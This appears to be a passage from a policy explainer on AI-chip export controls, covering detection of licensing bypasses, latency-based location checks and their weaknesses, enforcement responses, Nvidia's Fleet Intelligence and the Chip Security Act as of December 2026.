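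A fixed set sends no licence requests, so the authority can't use them to detect a bypass. In the earlier example, an owner joined sets by compromising 256 of 16,384 chips. An inspector would need to sample about 190 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of including a compromised one, and would then have to recognise the tampering. Measuring traffic between the sets should be easier. A set of 128 H100s using Covenant's training method would need about 160 times the suggested limit on communication outside the set, and encryption doesn't hide the volume of data.

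Some of the best evidence may come from people outside the scheme. Bloomberg reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, which made the servers, then confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. This discovery didn't rely on reports from the chips, but it came after the servers had reached China.

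### Checking location by response time

A chip can report any location its owner likes, and the walls of a data centre block GPS signals, which are also easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative that relies on the speed of light. The check works like this:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number.
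2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. It calculates the greatest distance a signal could have covered in that time.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply after t milliseconds puts the chip at most 150t km away. Suppose an owner says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there gets a reply in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 750 km, which rules out all of China. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,750 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds to reply, and longer in practice, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and cables don't run straight.

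The owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one could mean a distant chip or a busy network. Each millisecond the chip spends signing also adds 150 km to the estimate of how far away it could be.

Precision matters most near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 0.9 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the data centres. Transformer cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the value of the smuggled servers in the prosecutors' case.

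All of this depends on the owner being unable to copy the chip's private key. If the key were locked inside a chip in Shanghai, a relay in Malaysia would not help, because the random number would still have to travel to Shanghai and back. But if the owner could copy the key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could sign for the missing chip, and its reply would have a valid signature and arrive on time. One computer could do this for thousands of chips if the owner had all their keys.

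Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. Researchers have also demonstrated these checks with H100s, which shows that the measurement works. But the chips' owner cooperated, so the demonstration didn't test whether a hostile owner could extract the key. Petrie's 2025 licensing design, which keeps secrets out of the chip's main security circuits, would need a separate, protected key for location checks.

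A location check can't reveal a licensing bypass on a chip that stays where it is supposed to be. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, since a customer in China can rent one in Malaysia over the internet.

### What to do after a bypass

The authority has five main responses. The hardest case is an operator who is already cut off but no longer needs licences because they have a working bypass.

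1. It can withhold licences. This is quick, and the authority can reverse it if it has made a mistake. Chips that still obey the scheme stop once they have used up their allowance and any spare licences. A chip that no longer checks for a licence is unaffected, so this step fails against the cut-off operator, except on any chips that the operator hasn't yet unlocked.
2. It can have the maker revoke the flawed firmware. The maker must publish a corrected version first, or lawful owners would have nothing to run. The cut-off operator can ignore the update, so this step protects other chips from the flaw but doesn't restore control over the operator's.
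3. It can replace compromised keys. Until all lawful owners have installed firmware that recognises the authority's new key, it has to sign licences with both the old key and the new one. This step fails against the cut-off operator, who has no reason to install the new key.
4. It can inspect the site. This doesn't depend on the chip or on the operator's need for licences. Inspectors can confirm the bypass and, where the law allows, seize the chips. It works against the cut-off operator, but only if the inspectors can get in.
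5. It can refuse further sales. The installed chips keep running, but they wear out. If they last three years and their ages are evenly spread, the operator loses about a third of them in the first year. This puts pressure on a cut-off operator who wants newer chips, and much less on one who can smuggle them or buy from another supplier.

Only inspection with the power to seize chips can quickly stop an operator who has a working bypass. The other steps limit how far the bypass spreads or how long it remains useful.

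Repairs need the owner's cooperation, except that if somebody has copied a chip's attestation key, the authority can remove that key from its own list of trusted chips. After that, neither the chip nor anyone using the copied key can pass a location check or obtain a licence that requires attestation. The chip can still compute if it no longer needs a licence, but its owner can't use it to pass checks on behalf of other chips.

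The order of these steps can also change. If the evidence is weak, an unannounced inspection may be a better first step, because withholding licences warns the operator and ends the reports that came with each renewal. If the authority suspects a training run that could soon finish, it might accept those disadvantages and withhold licences immediately.

With a fixed set, the authority has less to withhold. If owners need a signed membership list to replace failed chips, the authority can refuse to sign one, but the set would then shrink slowly, as chips fail. An adjustable cap would let the authority order a lower limit, but a compromised chip could ignore the order.

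A seller's refusal to supply one company is easy to evade if another company can buy on its behalf, so governments may block sales to whole countries. The Standard reported that on 17 November 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries that Chinese companies had used to get computing power. Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Blocking whole countries is harder to evade, but it also affects lawful data centres in all four.

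### What exists in December 2026

The measures in use or under discussion in the United States mostly report on chips, and only Foster's proposal is designed to stop a chip from working.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a chip in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | In use | It may report the chip, which keeps working |
| Nvidia's requirement for some non-US cloud providers | Announced on 30 November | The same |
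| Chip Security Act | Congress has yet to pass it | Someone must notify the government, but the chip keeps working |
| Foster's licensing proposal | Planned for 2027 | The chip would not start without a licence |

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional service for monitoring data centres. The owner installs an open-source program on each server, which sends information about the chips' health and use to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia said in 2025 that the software could read data from GPUs but not change how they work.

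The service can also check attestation. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the GPU signs measurements of its own state, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware. The checks run daily or on demand, and the owner sees whether they passed or failed. They should reveal altered firmware if the root of trust is sound. They might miss a mistake like the one that defeated the mining limit, because a genuine Nvidia release could have genuine reference values. Nvidia could withdraw those values once it discovered the mistake, but that would only change the result of the check.

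Attestation, a signed check of a chip's integrity, is available only for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but an authority would be relying largely on data from a server that the owner controls.

Location reporting has limits too. The software can estimate a chip's position from network delays, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. In early November 2026, Nvidia required enrolment only from Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners. TechSpot's earlier claim that Nvidia could see chips in places where they weren't permitted was therefore too broad.

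On 30 November it extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the purpose is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues give an example of a single frontier training cluster with about that many chips, and the figure doesn't show how many of the covered GPUs are in places with a high risk of smuggling.

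TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and no precise method for checking location in audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that the company hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing. Nvidia could presumably stop supplying a provider that switched the software off, but the provider's existing chips would keep working. A shell company that bought servers without offering cloud services might fall outside the requirement. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery, which could catch some of these cases.

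The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The possible mechanisms include on-site audits, location trackers and legal attestations (formal statements by a company, not reports signed by a chip), according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the act could take effect without any change to the chips.

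*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the March text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported covered chips to have a mechanism for confirming that they haven't been diverted. It would also have to write a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever the mechanism fails to confirm this or there is evidence of tampering. Requiring a report when confirmation is missing is sensible when a bypassed chip gives no warning.

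It could also produce many reports. If 100,000 chips each had one check a day and 0.1 per cent of the checks failed for ordinary reasons, there would be 100 failures to explain every day. The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to add work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, who would also have to write regulations and process licence applications. The March text allows companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism, which should remove many false alarms but would also give smugglers more time.

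Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, and that owners could prepare for periodic audits. This is a good objection, given the alleged use of replicas, although the Commerce Department could still make the audits unannounced.

The act's second stage is the one that might lead to restrictions on chips. In the draft that CSIS analysed, the measures to study included throttling. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms, then up to two more to require them. If the act became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the department might not require the mechanisms until December 2030. A June version from the House Rules Committee (2026) kept the one-year deadline for the first stage.

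By early December the act was close to passage. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the act in the annual defence bill. His approval was the last the negotiators needed, and they had made only minimal changes to the act. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has passed every year for half a century.

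The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia contradicts this, but he said the company never put its view in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking is feasible, at least for owners who cooperate.

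Foster's own licensing proposal goes further than the act he co-sponsors, because it would stop an unlicensed chip from working. His 2025 plan was to prevent unlicensed chips from booting. A chip that checked its licence only at boot would keep running after the licence expired, until its next restart, whereas a meter could stop it in the middle of its work.
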